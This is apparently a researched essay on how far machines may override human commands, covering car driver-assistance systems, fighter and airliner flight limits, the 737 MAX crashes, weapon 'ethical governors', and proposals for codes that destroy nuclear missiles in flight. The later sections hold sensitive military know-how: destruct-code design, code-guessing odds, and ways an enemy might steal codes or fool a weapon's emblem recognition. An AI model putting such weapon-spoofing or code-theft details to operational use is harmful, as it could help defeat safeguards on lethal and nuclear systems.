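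The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "unnecessary" and noted that the same government department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The comparison is partly fair, but driverless cars usually have more sensors, and more expensive ones, than the family cars that the rule covers.

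### Shared steering

Automatic braking takes over for a second or two and then gives control back. Lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, works continuously, so the driver and the machine may be turning the wheel at the same time.

The steering motor in most of these cars combines two commands. One comes from the power steering, which amplifies the driver's torque, or twisting force. The other comes from a controller that turns the wheel toward the angle needed to follow the lane. In simplified form,

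motor torque = power-steering torque + K × lane-centring torque.

Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura call this blended control in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*. The weight K sets how much authority the machine has. Suppose a driver moves half a metre to the left to give a lorry more room, and the controller responds with 4 newton metres to the right. If K is 1 and we ignore any help from the power steering, the driver must hold the wheel against the full 4 newton metres. If K is 0.25, the driver feels only 1 newton metre, but the controller also has only a quarter of its torque to follow the next bend.

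Many carmakers avoid this compromise by switching lane centring off, or sharply reducing its weight, when the driver's torque passes a threshold. The driver can then override it easily, but has to notice whether it is on or off. Fuchs and colleagues, who work for the steering supplier JTEKT, think this switching confuses drivers and encourages them to leave the steering to the machine.

They prefer admittance control, which combines angles instead of torques. A computer model estimates how far the driver's push would have turned the wheel and adds that angle to the machine's target. If the driver lets go, the motor follows the lane precisely. If the driver pushes, the car goes where the driver wants and the system stays on.

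Drivers could still stop paying attention if the car steers accurately. Fuchs and colleagues therefore also designed a version that helps only while the driver applies some torque. Six experienced drivers tried it on a straight kilometre of road at 50 km/h. The researchers measured the power each driver put into the wheel, which is torque multiplied by the wheel's turning speed. The drivers did more of the steering than with ordinary lane centring and less than when steering unaided. The test shows that the idea works mechanically, but with so few drivers on such an easy road, it provides little evidence about attention on a long trip.

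Some evidence also comes from owners. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 US drivers for IIHS. The Ford and Nissan systems kept lane centring on while the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering. The Tesla and General Motors systems switched lane centring off when the driver steered. The owners watched videos of an empty road, a pickup and trailer driving close to the lane line, and the same trailer swerving, then described what they would do.

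Owners of cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer toward the side of the lane in all three situations, and more likely to want their hands on the wheel when the trailer was beside them. This suggests that sharing the steering keeps drivers more engaged. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can correct the machine sooner.

However, the survey recorded what people said they would do, and they had chosen their own cars, so people who like to steer may have picked cars that let them. Most owners in every group, including those whose system switched off, believed their system was cooperative, so the differences probably did not come from an accurate understanding of the design. They could still have come from habit, if drivers had become used to how their car responded.

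### Pulling a fighter aircraft out of a dive

The military counterpart of automatic braking is the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014 and later added to the F-35. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented in cloud or concentrate on a target for too long. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way in response.

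The system compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. Several times a second, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an emergency recovery began at that moment. As long as this path clears the ground by a safety margin, the system does nothing. When the path is about to touch the margin, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls the nose up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

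The height at which it must act depends heavily on the angle of the dive. An aircraft that pulls up from a dive at angle γ loses roughly

v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

in height, where v is its speed and n is the strength of the pull in multiples of g. At 900 km/h and 5 g, this comes to about 470 metres for a 45-degree dive and about 100 metres for a 20-degree dive, before adding the time needed to roll upright. An alarm set at a fixed height would therefore come too late in a steep dive or sound constantly in low-level flight.

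Waiting until the last moment also avoids most conflicts with the pilot. The designers ranked their goals as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot and avoiding collisions, in that order. They set the automatic recovery to start so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If the aircraft is still diving then, the pilot has very probably made a mistake or lost consciousness. A pilot who disagrees can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick, which may be necessary if the map or the navigation data are wrong.

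During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep, supersonic dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he did not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before he came round. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. Some of those pilots might have recovered without it, but an unconscious pilot had almost no chance of doing so.

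Auto GCAS is a favourable case because climbing is rarely dangerous, and a needless climb usually does little more than spoil a manoeuvre. Braking on a clear road is riskier. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis can also act unless an operator stops them, but their mistakes can kill people. A nuclear force that launched unless the president vetoed it would have the same structure, but a needless launch would have none of the safety of a needless climb, because the missiles could not be recalled if the veto came late.

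## The case for machines that can refuse a human command

An override helps only when the person using it is right. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may push harder when the car doesn't slow down, and a machine that treated a hard push as an override would let the car accelerate. Supporters of hard protection conclude that some commands are so likely to be mistakes, or would do so much harm, that a machine should block them with no option to override. The electronic locks on nuclear weapons are based on the same idea.

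### Blocking an action and starting one

A machine that can only block actions looks safer than one that can start them. If a weapon can refuse to fire but can't choose a target, a software fault stops the commander from taking a shot. A fault in a weapon that selects its own targets can kill people whom nobody meant to attack.

The argument for letting a machine refuse a command holds as long as doing nothing leaves the system in a safe state. A stationary car that refuses to accelerate towards a wall stays where it is. But a car that refuses to leave its lane keeps moving at 100 km/h towards whatever is ahead, and an air-defence battery that refuses to fire lets the incoming missile through.

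Blocking a human command can also require the machine to act. A computer has to move control surfaces on the tail to keep a pilot from raising an aircraft's nose too far. If the computer's data are wrong, the same mechanism can push the nose down in level flight, as has happened on both Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

### A lane change into the path of a faster car

Inagaki and Sheridan use their lane-change example to compare a warning, soft protection and hard protection. In their notation, A now means that the driver is starting a lane change, and BO means that the driver breaks it off. The chance of preventing the collision is

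- P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning) with a warning
- P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection) with soft protection
- P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) with hard protection.

Suppose the computer detects 90% of lane changes in time and recognises 95% of unsafe gaps. Suppose also that 60% of drivers give up the lane change when they hear a warning, and 80% when the wheel stiffens.

| Design | Collisions prevented in 1,000 dangerous lane changes | Effect of a mistake on a safe lane change |
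|---|---|---|
| Warning | 513 | A needless sound |
| Soft protection | 684 | A stiff wheel that the driver can push through |
| Hard protection | 855 | The driver can't change lanes |

The chance of a mistake on a safe lane change is the same in all three designs, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). If the computer misjudges 1% of safe gaps, and drivers make a million safe lane changes for every 1,000 dangerous ones, it will wrongly oppose 9,000 safe lane changes. Hard protection prevents 171 more collisions than soft protection, but it also blocks those 9,000 lane changes. Most of the blocked drivers would lose a few seconds or miss an exit. If blocking led to a crash as bad as the ones prevented in more than about 2% of these cases, soft protection would be the better choice.

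Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce these mistakes. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to have fewer misses. Drivers also differ in skill and in how large a gap they consider safe, so no single threshold suits everyone.

Protection does have one advantage over a warning when the computer wrongly infers that the driver means to change lanes. A warning annoys the driver, but a silent block on the steering goes unnoticed because the driver is going straight on and isn't turning the wheel against it.

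The model leaves out the driver who swerves to avoid a child. If the next lane is occupied, the computer correctly classifies the situation as unsafe, but hitting another car may be better than hitting the child. A computer that checks only the next lane can't compare the two, and hard protection prevents the driver from acting on that comparison.

### Airbus and Boeing

Airliner manufacturers have argued for decades about whether limits on the pilot should be hard or soft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two philosophies. Both Airbus and Boeing make fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Airbus uses hard limits, which keep the pilot from damaging the aircraft or losing control of it. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn and resist the pilot, but the pilot can override them.

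| | Airbus A320 (normal mode) | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The pilot can't exceed 67° | The control wheel resists beyond about 35°, but the pilot can push through |
| Nose angle | At most 30° up and 15° down | No fixed limit |
| Load | At most 2.5 g with flaps retracted | No fixed limit |
| Stall | The computer stops the nose rising before the wing stalls | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can keep pulling |
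| Excess speed | The computer raises the nose | The column gets heavier, but the pilot can keep pushing |

Hard limits let a pilot react quickly without fear of overdoing it. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will give the steepest climb the wing can sustain.

Soft limits leave room for emergencies the designers did not foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at up to 5 g, twice the 2.5 g the structure was designed to carry in service, and landed with a damaged tail. Pulling out of a dive at a steady 2.5 g takes about 2.7 times as much height as at 5 g. The case does not settle the argument, however, because hard limits on bank might have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

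Hard limits can also disappear when pilots need them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the hard stall limit. A pilot pulled the nose up until the wing stalled, and the crew never recovered, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash to human error combined with a confusing flood of alerts, and report concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation.

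A year earlier, a hard limit had caused an accident. A faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, another A330, sent the flight computers false readings of the wing's angle to the air. The computers acted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down at cruising altitude. The aircraft did not respond at first when the captain pulled back on the stick. The dive threw people against the ceiling and injured 119 of the 315 on board.

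Kahn and colleagues judge that either philosophy works when a manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Both companies have good safety records, and accidents are too rare to show which kind of limit is better.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing departed from its philosophy with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to lift the nose in steep climbs and tight turns, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the air. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go.

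In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, use the 737 MAX crashes to argue against machines that can refuse. Like Billings, they argue that people need authority because they bear responsibility, and conclude that people must always be able to take full control. Kahn and colleagues point out that pilots could override MCAS, but that Boeing had not explained the change well enough.

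Both descriptions are partly right. Two switches cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and a different Lion Air crew had used them to save the same aircraft the day before it crashed. But on earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the automatic movement by pulling back on the control column, and Boeing had disabled this for MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

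An override doesn't help if the pilot can't find and use it in time to prevent the damage. Boeing's redesign of the 737 MAX's flight-control software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

### Pedal-error control in cars

Refusal has a more promising use in cars. Pedal-error control detects an obstacle close to the car, usually with ultrasonic sensors, cameras or radar. If the driver then stamps on the accelerator, the computer cuts the power and, in some cars, also brakes. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*.

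Flooring the accelerator overrides automatic emergency braking, but doing so in a car parked a metre from a shop window is almost certainly a mistake. Pedal-error control therefore has to ignore an input that other systems treat as an override.

When Japan proposed an international rule on acceleration control for pedal error in 2022, the German delegate said that such systems needed regulation because they could override the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), the carmakers' representative replied that regulators had not yet accepted this for simple systems such as emergency braking. Japan's position had changed since the late 1990s, when a national project drew up guidelines, described by Inagaki, under which the driver should be able to override any assistance system in action.

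UN Regulation No. 175, which came into force on 23 June 2025, sets a common standard for approving systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The United Nations treaty record (2024) lists 59 parties, but each country decides whether to require the systems. Japan will require them in new models of passenger car without a clutch pedal from September 2028, or a year later for imported models, according to *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, an outline by the country's transport ministry (MLIT).

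In the test, the car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester pushes the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² reaches √(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 m/s, or 10.8 km/h, after 1.5 metres. If it hits the obstacle, it must be going 7.6 km/h or less to pass, with at most about half the energy it would have had at 10.8 km/h.

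Japan widened the rule in January 2026. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* adds pedestrians as obstacles, cars already creeping forward, and goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes. The wider rule applies from September 2030 to new models and from September 2032 to models already in production. South Korea proposed a similar requirement in October 2025, which would start with passenger cars in January 2029, according to Asia Business Daily.

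The protection isn't absolute, because the standard allows the function to be off as long as the car shows this to the driver. A driver who needs to push a broken-down car out of the way could turn the function off first, but a driver who is making a mistake is unlikely to do so.

Carmakers already sell cars with pedal-error control, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that none had been certified under the UN regulation by May 2026. Unwanted activation is still a concern. GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) summarises a September meeting that discussed the problem at intersections and railway crossings. A driver trapped on the tracks may have to accelerate through a closed barrier, and a system that blocked the acceleration would keep the car on the tracks.

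### Drivers who met a car that overrode them

In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested how 24 people in a driving simulator reacted when the car took control without warning. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as the driver pulled out, and the driver's car braked and steered left to avoid it. On another, the researchers asked drivers to send a text message so that they would miss a turning, and the car braked hard and took the turning for them. Half the drivers heard beeps during the takeover, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

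Afterwards, 23 of the 24 drivers said they would like the safety function in their own car. Opinions on the navigation function were mixed, and drivers fought it by steering, braking or accelerating. People seem to accept an override more readily when it prevents a crash than when it corrects their route.

The video recordings give a stronger reason for hard protection. Most drivers kept pressing the accelerator while the car was avoiding the police car. If the system had treated that pressure as an override, it would have stopped braking. Some drivers lifted their foot when they heard the explanation, so spoken explanations may help. But a few then waited, unsure whether they could drive again, and one asked the car for permission, so the handover back to the driver needs to be designed as carefully as the takeover.

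Drivers were much less willing to give up control in principle. In a written questionnaire, only eight said they would hand control to the car in critical situations, while ten said it depended and six preferred to drive without automation. Fourteen said they would stop using the system if it behaved erratically and lost their trust, and only two said they would continue. The simulated car never made a mistake, and the drivers came from the car supplier Bosch and a university, with almost all rating themselves as keen on technology. The enthusiasm of 23 people in those conditions is weak evidence of how the public would react after one wrong intervention.

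### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a similar check for armed robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His "ethical governor" stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

1. The governor starts with permission to fire set to "no".
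2. It compares the proposed attack with prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Breaking any one of them blocks the attack.
3. It checks that at least one instruction for the mission requires the attack. Otherwise, the robot does not fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and their property for different weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions. If no combination keeps that harm in proportion to the military aim, it blocks the attack.

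Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in computer simulations. One was based on a 2006 case in which US forces held their fire on Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery. The simulated robot identified the fighters as valid targets but did not fire, because the rules prohibited attacks on cemeteries.

In Arkin's design, a commander can override the robot's refusal to attack. The robot must first explain which rule the attack would break, and the override needs two-key authorisation, which makes it deliberate and records who is responsible. The governor is therefore a strong form of soft protection. The override lets a commander act on information the robot lacks, for example that the men in the cemetery have begun to shoot. The governor can't stop a commander who is determined to commit a war crime, but it makes the crime harder to hide.

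Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey object that no machine can reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Even a governor with the right rules would misapply them if it misread the scene. Arkin replies that a robot only needs to do better than soldiers, who fight under fear and anger. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The survey supports his doubts about people, but it is no evidence that a machine would recognise non-combatants any better.

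### Weapons that call off an attack

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott avoid part of this problem in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). In their proposal, a person chooses the target, and the weapon only looks for things it clearly must not attack, such as a red cross, a red crescent or a person surrendering. If it recognises one, it calls off the attack. They call this "minimally just" AI, in contrast to a "maximally just" system such as Arkin's, which would have to decide whether each attack is lawful.

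For a missile, refusing a command would mean automatically aborting the strike. Suppose a missile flying at 250 m/s can recognise a red cross on a roof from 1,500 metres, or six seconds before impact. To miss the building by 100 metres while turning at 3 g, it must begin the turn about 2.6 seconds before impact. That leaves the computer about 3.4 seconds to confirm the identification.

In 2015, a US AC-130 gunship mistakenly fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had sent the target's coordinates to headquarters about a minute earlier, but nobody there noticed that they matched a hospital on the no-strike list. A fire-control computer with that list could have blocked the attack. A system that used a camera to detect a red cross might not have, because US investigators found that the building had no emblem that the crew could readily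 recognise at night.

The most obvious objection is that enemies could paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. Defenders can reply that the law already forbids this, that using the emblem to kill or wound by deception is a war crime, and that human soldiers face the same trick. A commander who sees through it can use a different weapon. These replies are weaker if the abort is perfectly predictable. An enemy can't be sure that a pilot will believe a painted cross, but could test a captured missile to find a marking that makes it turn away every time. The enemy might also find a pattern that looks meaningless to a person but that the software mistakes for an emblem. It isn't clear that displaying such a pattern would break the law. A list of registered hospitals would be harder to fake than a symbol, but would leave out ambulances and people trying to surrender.

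Commanders might also check targets less carefully if they expected the weapon to abort mistaken attacks. That would be dangerous because a target can be unlawful even when the weapon detects no red cross, since most civilians and their homes carry no emblem.

A hard refusal can be stricter than the law. A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy and ignore a warning to stop. Arkin's two-key override could allow for that case before launch, but two officers could hardly review a missile's refusal in the 3.4 seconds before it had to turn. The commander would have to switch off the check for that attack in advance, and the missile would then hit the hospital even if the fighters had left and only patients remained.

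## Aborting a nuclear launch after it has been ordered

An ICBM flies for about half an hour, whereas a cruise missile that detects a hospital has only seconds to turn away. Half an hour is long enough for a president to learn that a warning was false or that a crew fired without orders, but the president can't stop the missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), a US advocacy group, points out that nuclear missiles carry no mechanism to abort a mistaken launch.

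Test missiles carry self-destruct explosives that let a range safety officer destroy a missile that flies off course. In the third test of the Trident II submarine missile, an officer came within seconds of doing so. Armed missiles lack these explosives because the US military feared that an enemy would find a way to set them off. General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and ICBMs, said that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give enemy agents a way to "dud" the weapon (Allen and Levin, 2024, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*).

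### A duty to destroy stray missiles

Article 2 of the 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless applies to nuclear accidents that could start a war. The country that owns the weapon must "immediately make every effort to take necessary measures to render harmless or destroy" it before it causes damage.

The physicist Sherman Frankel argues in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that after a mistaken launch, only a device that destroys or diverts the missile in flight could do this. The US government had deployed no such device, and Frankel searched Air Force and contractors' archives and found no official study of one. A lawyer could reply that "every effort" covers only the means a country already has. On that reading, the promise means little for missiles, because a country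 without the device can only warn the target.

In 1990 Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a "fail-safe review" of US and Soviet safeguards. He wanted the Pentagon to overrule Air Force and Navy objections to a mechanism for destroying missiles in flight. The services had argued that an adversary could use it to neutralise a US strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch*.

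Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then chartered a review committee, which reported in 1992. Much of its report remains secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) shows that a study group considered destruct devices for all US long-range ballistic missiles and for cruise missiles, and later for short-range missiles and bombs. The group identified five options, which the public summary names but does not describe: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source.

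The committee's advice on destruct devices isn't public either. Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that the United States still had no such devices. Congress has also ordered a new review of safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that Nunn co-chairs, had campaigned for the review since early 2020.

### Bombers that turn back

Positive control, the rule for bombers that take off on a warning, is a safeguard of this kind. Crews fly to a set point and turn back unless they receive a coded order to go on, so they return if the radio fails. A missile in flight, by contrast, will hit its target unless something stops it.

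According to the National Security Archive (2019), the planners who worried about "irrecallable" missiles in 1960 saw the ability to recall bombers as an important advantage. Pentagon officials used the same argument thirty years later to promote the slow-flying B-2.

Positive control makes a false alarm less dangerous, but it also makes a real order to attack less certain to be carried out. If the order reaches 95% of crews, the other 5% turn back. If an enemy jammed the radio, many more would turn back.

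### Locks that need a code

A permissive action link (PAL) is an electronic lock that works before launch, keeping a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Elliott (2005) explains in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that the United States first wanted these locks to keep control of weapons it was stationing in allied countries. The lock on the B83 bomb can also destroy vital parts of the weapon.

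A lock can also obstruct an authorised launch. By Elliott's account, Strategic Air Command set all the codes for its Minuteman missiles to 00000000, so that the locks would not slow a launch in a crisis, and did not activate them until 1977. The Air Force has denied using that code. If only one headquarters holds the codes, an enemy can paralyse the force by destroying that headquarters, but giving them to many junior officers makes theft or an unauthorised launch more likely.

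The Navy resisted locks the longest, arguing that they were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence. It appears to have finished adding coded controls to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997, after the 1992 review.

PALs stop people who don't have the code, but not a president who gives a valid order because of a false alarm, and they may not stop a fault in the missile itself. On January 10, 1984, a guidance computer in a Minuteman III malfunctioned, and operators in the nearby command centre received a message that the missile was starting its launch sequence on its own. It carried three warheads, and nobody could have stopped it once it was in the air. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* recounts that security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied any real risk, but the Air Force had a procedure for parking the truck, so someone had thought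 such a launch possible.

### Frankel's design

Frankel proposed a "destructive action link" for that situation. The country that fired the missile would detect the launch, decide whether to abort it, send a signal, destroy the warhead and prove to the target country that it had done so.

Radar near the missile field, sensors beside the silos or circuits in the launch control centre could detect an ICBM launch. Early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhausts, could confirm it, and US satellites were already in position to see US launches. Satellites could also detect missiles launched from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so Frankel would have each one signal its launch by radio. Since cruise missiles fly for hours, the signal could be delayed until it no longer gave away the launch position.

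The decision to abort stays with people. Frankel reasons that only those with authority to order a launch can say that a launch was unauthorised, so the president and the other national command authorities would give the destruct order. The officers who carry out launches would have no control over the destruct signal. If the president had legally passed launch authority to a lower commander, destruct authority would pass to the same level. This arrangement works well against a crew that fires without orders, but it helps less when the president has made the mistake, because the president must then recognise and reverse it before the missile lands.

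A control centre would then send the missile a code by satellite, because the Earth's curvature blocks a direct signal. The code is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. An enemy who intercepts encrypted words may find patterns in them, but intercepting one random number would not help them predict the next.

The missile field would change the codes periodically and send each new one to the control centre in encrypted form. Both places hold a copy of a second random number, called the key. Under Frankel's rule, the missile field compares the code with the key and writes 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the result is 010011, and the field sends only this result. The control centre applies the same rule to 010011 and its copy of the key, and gets 011010 back. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about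 the code, as long as nobody uses the same key twice.

Frankel prefers to destroy the warhead in mid-course, far above the Earth. Explosives like those on test missiles could break up the rocket during its first few minutes, before it appeared on the target's radar, but detecting the launch and deciding what to do could easily take longer than that. If the missile has already released several warheads by mid-course, each needs its own receiver.

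The cheapest method would be a signal that disarmed the warhead. But the target country would still see the warhead coming and might retaliate before it landed. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but the sender could fake one that left the warhead intact. Frankel's most convincing proof of destruction is a very small nuclear explosion, which the warhead could produce by firing its trigger inefficiently or by shutting off the supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion. Satellites could detect the X-rays from this explosion. The sender would also tell the target country the missile's position, time and trajectory over a direct line, so that its officers knew where to look.

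The nuclear option has serious drawbacks. A far larger US test in space in 1962 damaged several satellites, and a treaty has banned nuclear explosions there since 1963. In a crisis, the target's officers might also mistake the flash for an attack on their warning satellites.

A cruise missile is easier to abort. Its computer could disarm the warhead, steer the missile towards an empty stretch of ocean, and make it climb so that radar could follow it.

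### The 12-watt transmitter

Frankel calculated the transmitter power to show that the design needed no unusual equipment. He assumed that a satellite would send 50 different codes of 32 bits, six times each, or 9,600 bits in all. The transmission would last ten minutes, but nine-tenths of that time would be silence between messages. The bits would have to fit into the remaining 60 seconds, which requires 160 bits per second and a receiver bandwidth of about 160 hertz.

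The receiver's own warmth produces noise. Its power is kTΔν, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 160 = 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.

Frankel wanted a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. A factor of ten makes reception reliable, and another factor of ten allows for losses in the equipment.

How much the satellite must transmit depends on three more quantities:

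- The distance R is about 42,000 km for a geosynchronous satellite, which stays above roughly the same part of the Earth. Frankel measured from the Earth's centre, which slightly overstates the distance.
- The gain G shows how strongly the satellite's dish concentrates the signal. For a dish of diameter D and radio waves of length λ, it is (πD/λ)². A 40-centimetre dish and 10-centimetre waves give 158.
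- The effective area σ of the warhead's antenna is λ²/4π, or about 0.0008 square metres, if it receives equally from all directions.

The signal spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πR², so the required power is

(6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 4πR²) / (Gσ) ≈ 12 watts.

An LED light bulb uses about as much power. The calculation doesn't account for jamming. The target country has no reason to jam a signal that would save it, but a third country that wanted the war might.

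### The odds of guessing a code

A string of 32 bits has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. If the receiver accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of guessing the code is

100 / 4,294,967,296,

or about 1 in 43 million. An enemy who made 100 guesses at each of 400 missiles, all with different codes, would have about a 1 in 107,000 chance of destroying even one.

The slow receiver gives further protection because trying every code at 160 bits per second would take 27 years. Frankel would also keep the receiver's frequency and listening times secret and change them regularly. But limiting the number of attempts would let anyone who wanted a stray missile to land lock out the real code by sending 100 wrong ones.

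### Stolen codes and the disable code

An enemy is much more likely to steal a destruct code than to guess it. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold American cipher keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. Stolen destruct codes would be worse than stolen messages, because an enemy with the full set could destroy an entire retaliatory strike in flight.

Frankel would divide the codes among several hardened sites, so that a spy at one missile field could affect only a small part of the force. He would also split individual codes, so that a centre would need, say, any three of five pieces to reconstruct one. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of losing its piece to a spy and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, a spy gets enough pieces 0.12% of the time, and the president can't assemble the code 0.9% of the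 time. With the whole code stored at one site, the risks would be 5% and 10%. The benefit disappears if one traitor has access to several sites, as a senior communications officer might.

No arrangement makes theft of destruct codes impossible, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel's answer is a "disable code" that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism stays active in peacetime and in a crisis. After an irreversible decision to go to war, the control centre sends the disable code, which makes any stolen destruct code useless. It can do this even before the launch order. Senior commanders who delegate launch authority could keep the disable codes to themselves, so that they could still destroy a missile that a junior commander fired through a misunderstanding.

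The disable code protects missiles only once their launch is final. Missiles fired on a warning would have to keep the destruct mechanism active for much of their flight so that the launch could still be aborted. During that time, an attacker with stolen codes could destroy them.

Allen and Levin reply that modern encryption has made a radio link far easier to secure than in Power's day, and that the military could load new codes into each missile immediately before launch. Late loading would protect against a spy who had copied earlier codes, but not against someone who had tampered with the computers that create the codes or the chips that check them. Allen and Levin accept that their proposal depends on secure electronics. States do look for such weaknesses. Futter (2016) reports in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* that US officials were considering cyberattacks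 on enemy missiles and command systems.

### Garwin's case for launching under attack

The connection between in-flight destruction and launch on warning predates Frankel's design, and he credits it to the physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin's 1979 article, *Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability*, proposed launching under attack because missiles in silos were vulnerable. Frankel also cites the article for command-destruct systems.

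In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin argued that a rational Soviet planner would have to assume that the United States could launch its missiles under attack, and would therefore expect to hit empty silos. He did not want either country to rely on such a launch, but considered it a valuable last resort if submarines unexpectedly became vulnerable. He also hoped that the Soviet Union had the same ability, because a country that feared losing its missiles might feel it had to strike first.

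He described launching under attack as a simple choice between yes and no. A destruct mechanism would add a second choice some minutes later, when the president might know more.

### Allen and Levin's proposal

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, co-founder and chief executive of Amida Technology Solutions, want the Pentagon to include an abort link in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III. Their assurance that the technology is ready comes partly from someone in the technology business. Under their proposal, the president would decide whether to abort if the launch was an accident or if the two countries reconciled while the missile was in flight.

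They give the following timeline for an ICBM fired from the continental United States at Russia.

| Phase | Approximate time after launch | Chance to abort |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 0–5 minutes | Ground stations, ships and satellites can reach the rocket, which could destroy itself |
| Coasting through space | 5–29 minutes | Satellites and ground stations can still send a signal to disarm the warhead |
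| Re-entry and descent | Last minute | Plasma, a layer of electrically charged gas, blocks radio until the final few seconds |

A submarine missile takes about half as long, which leaves roughly nine minutes of coasting.

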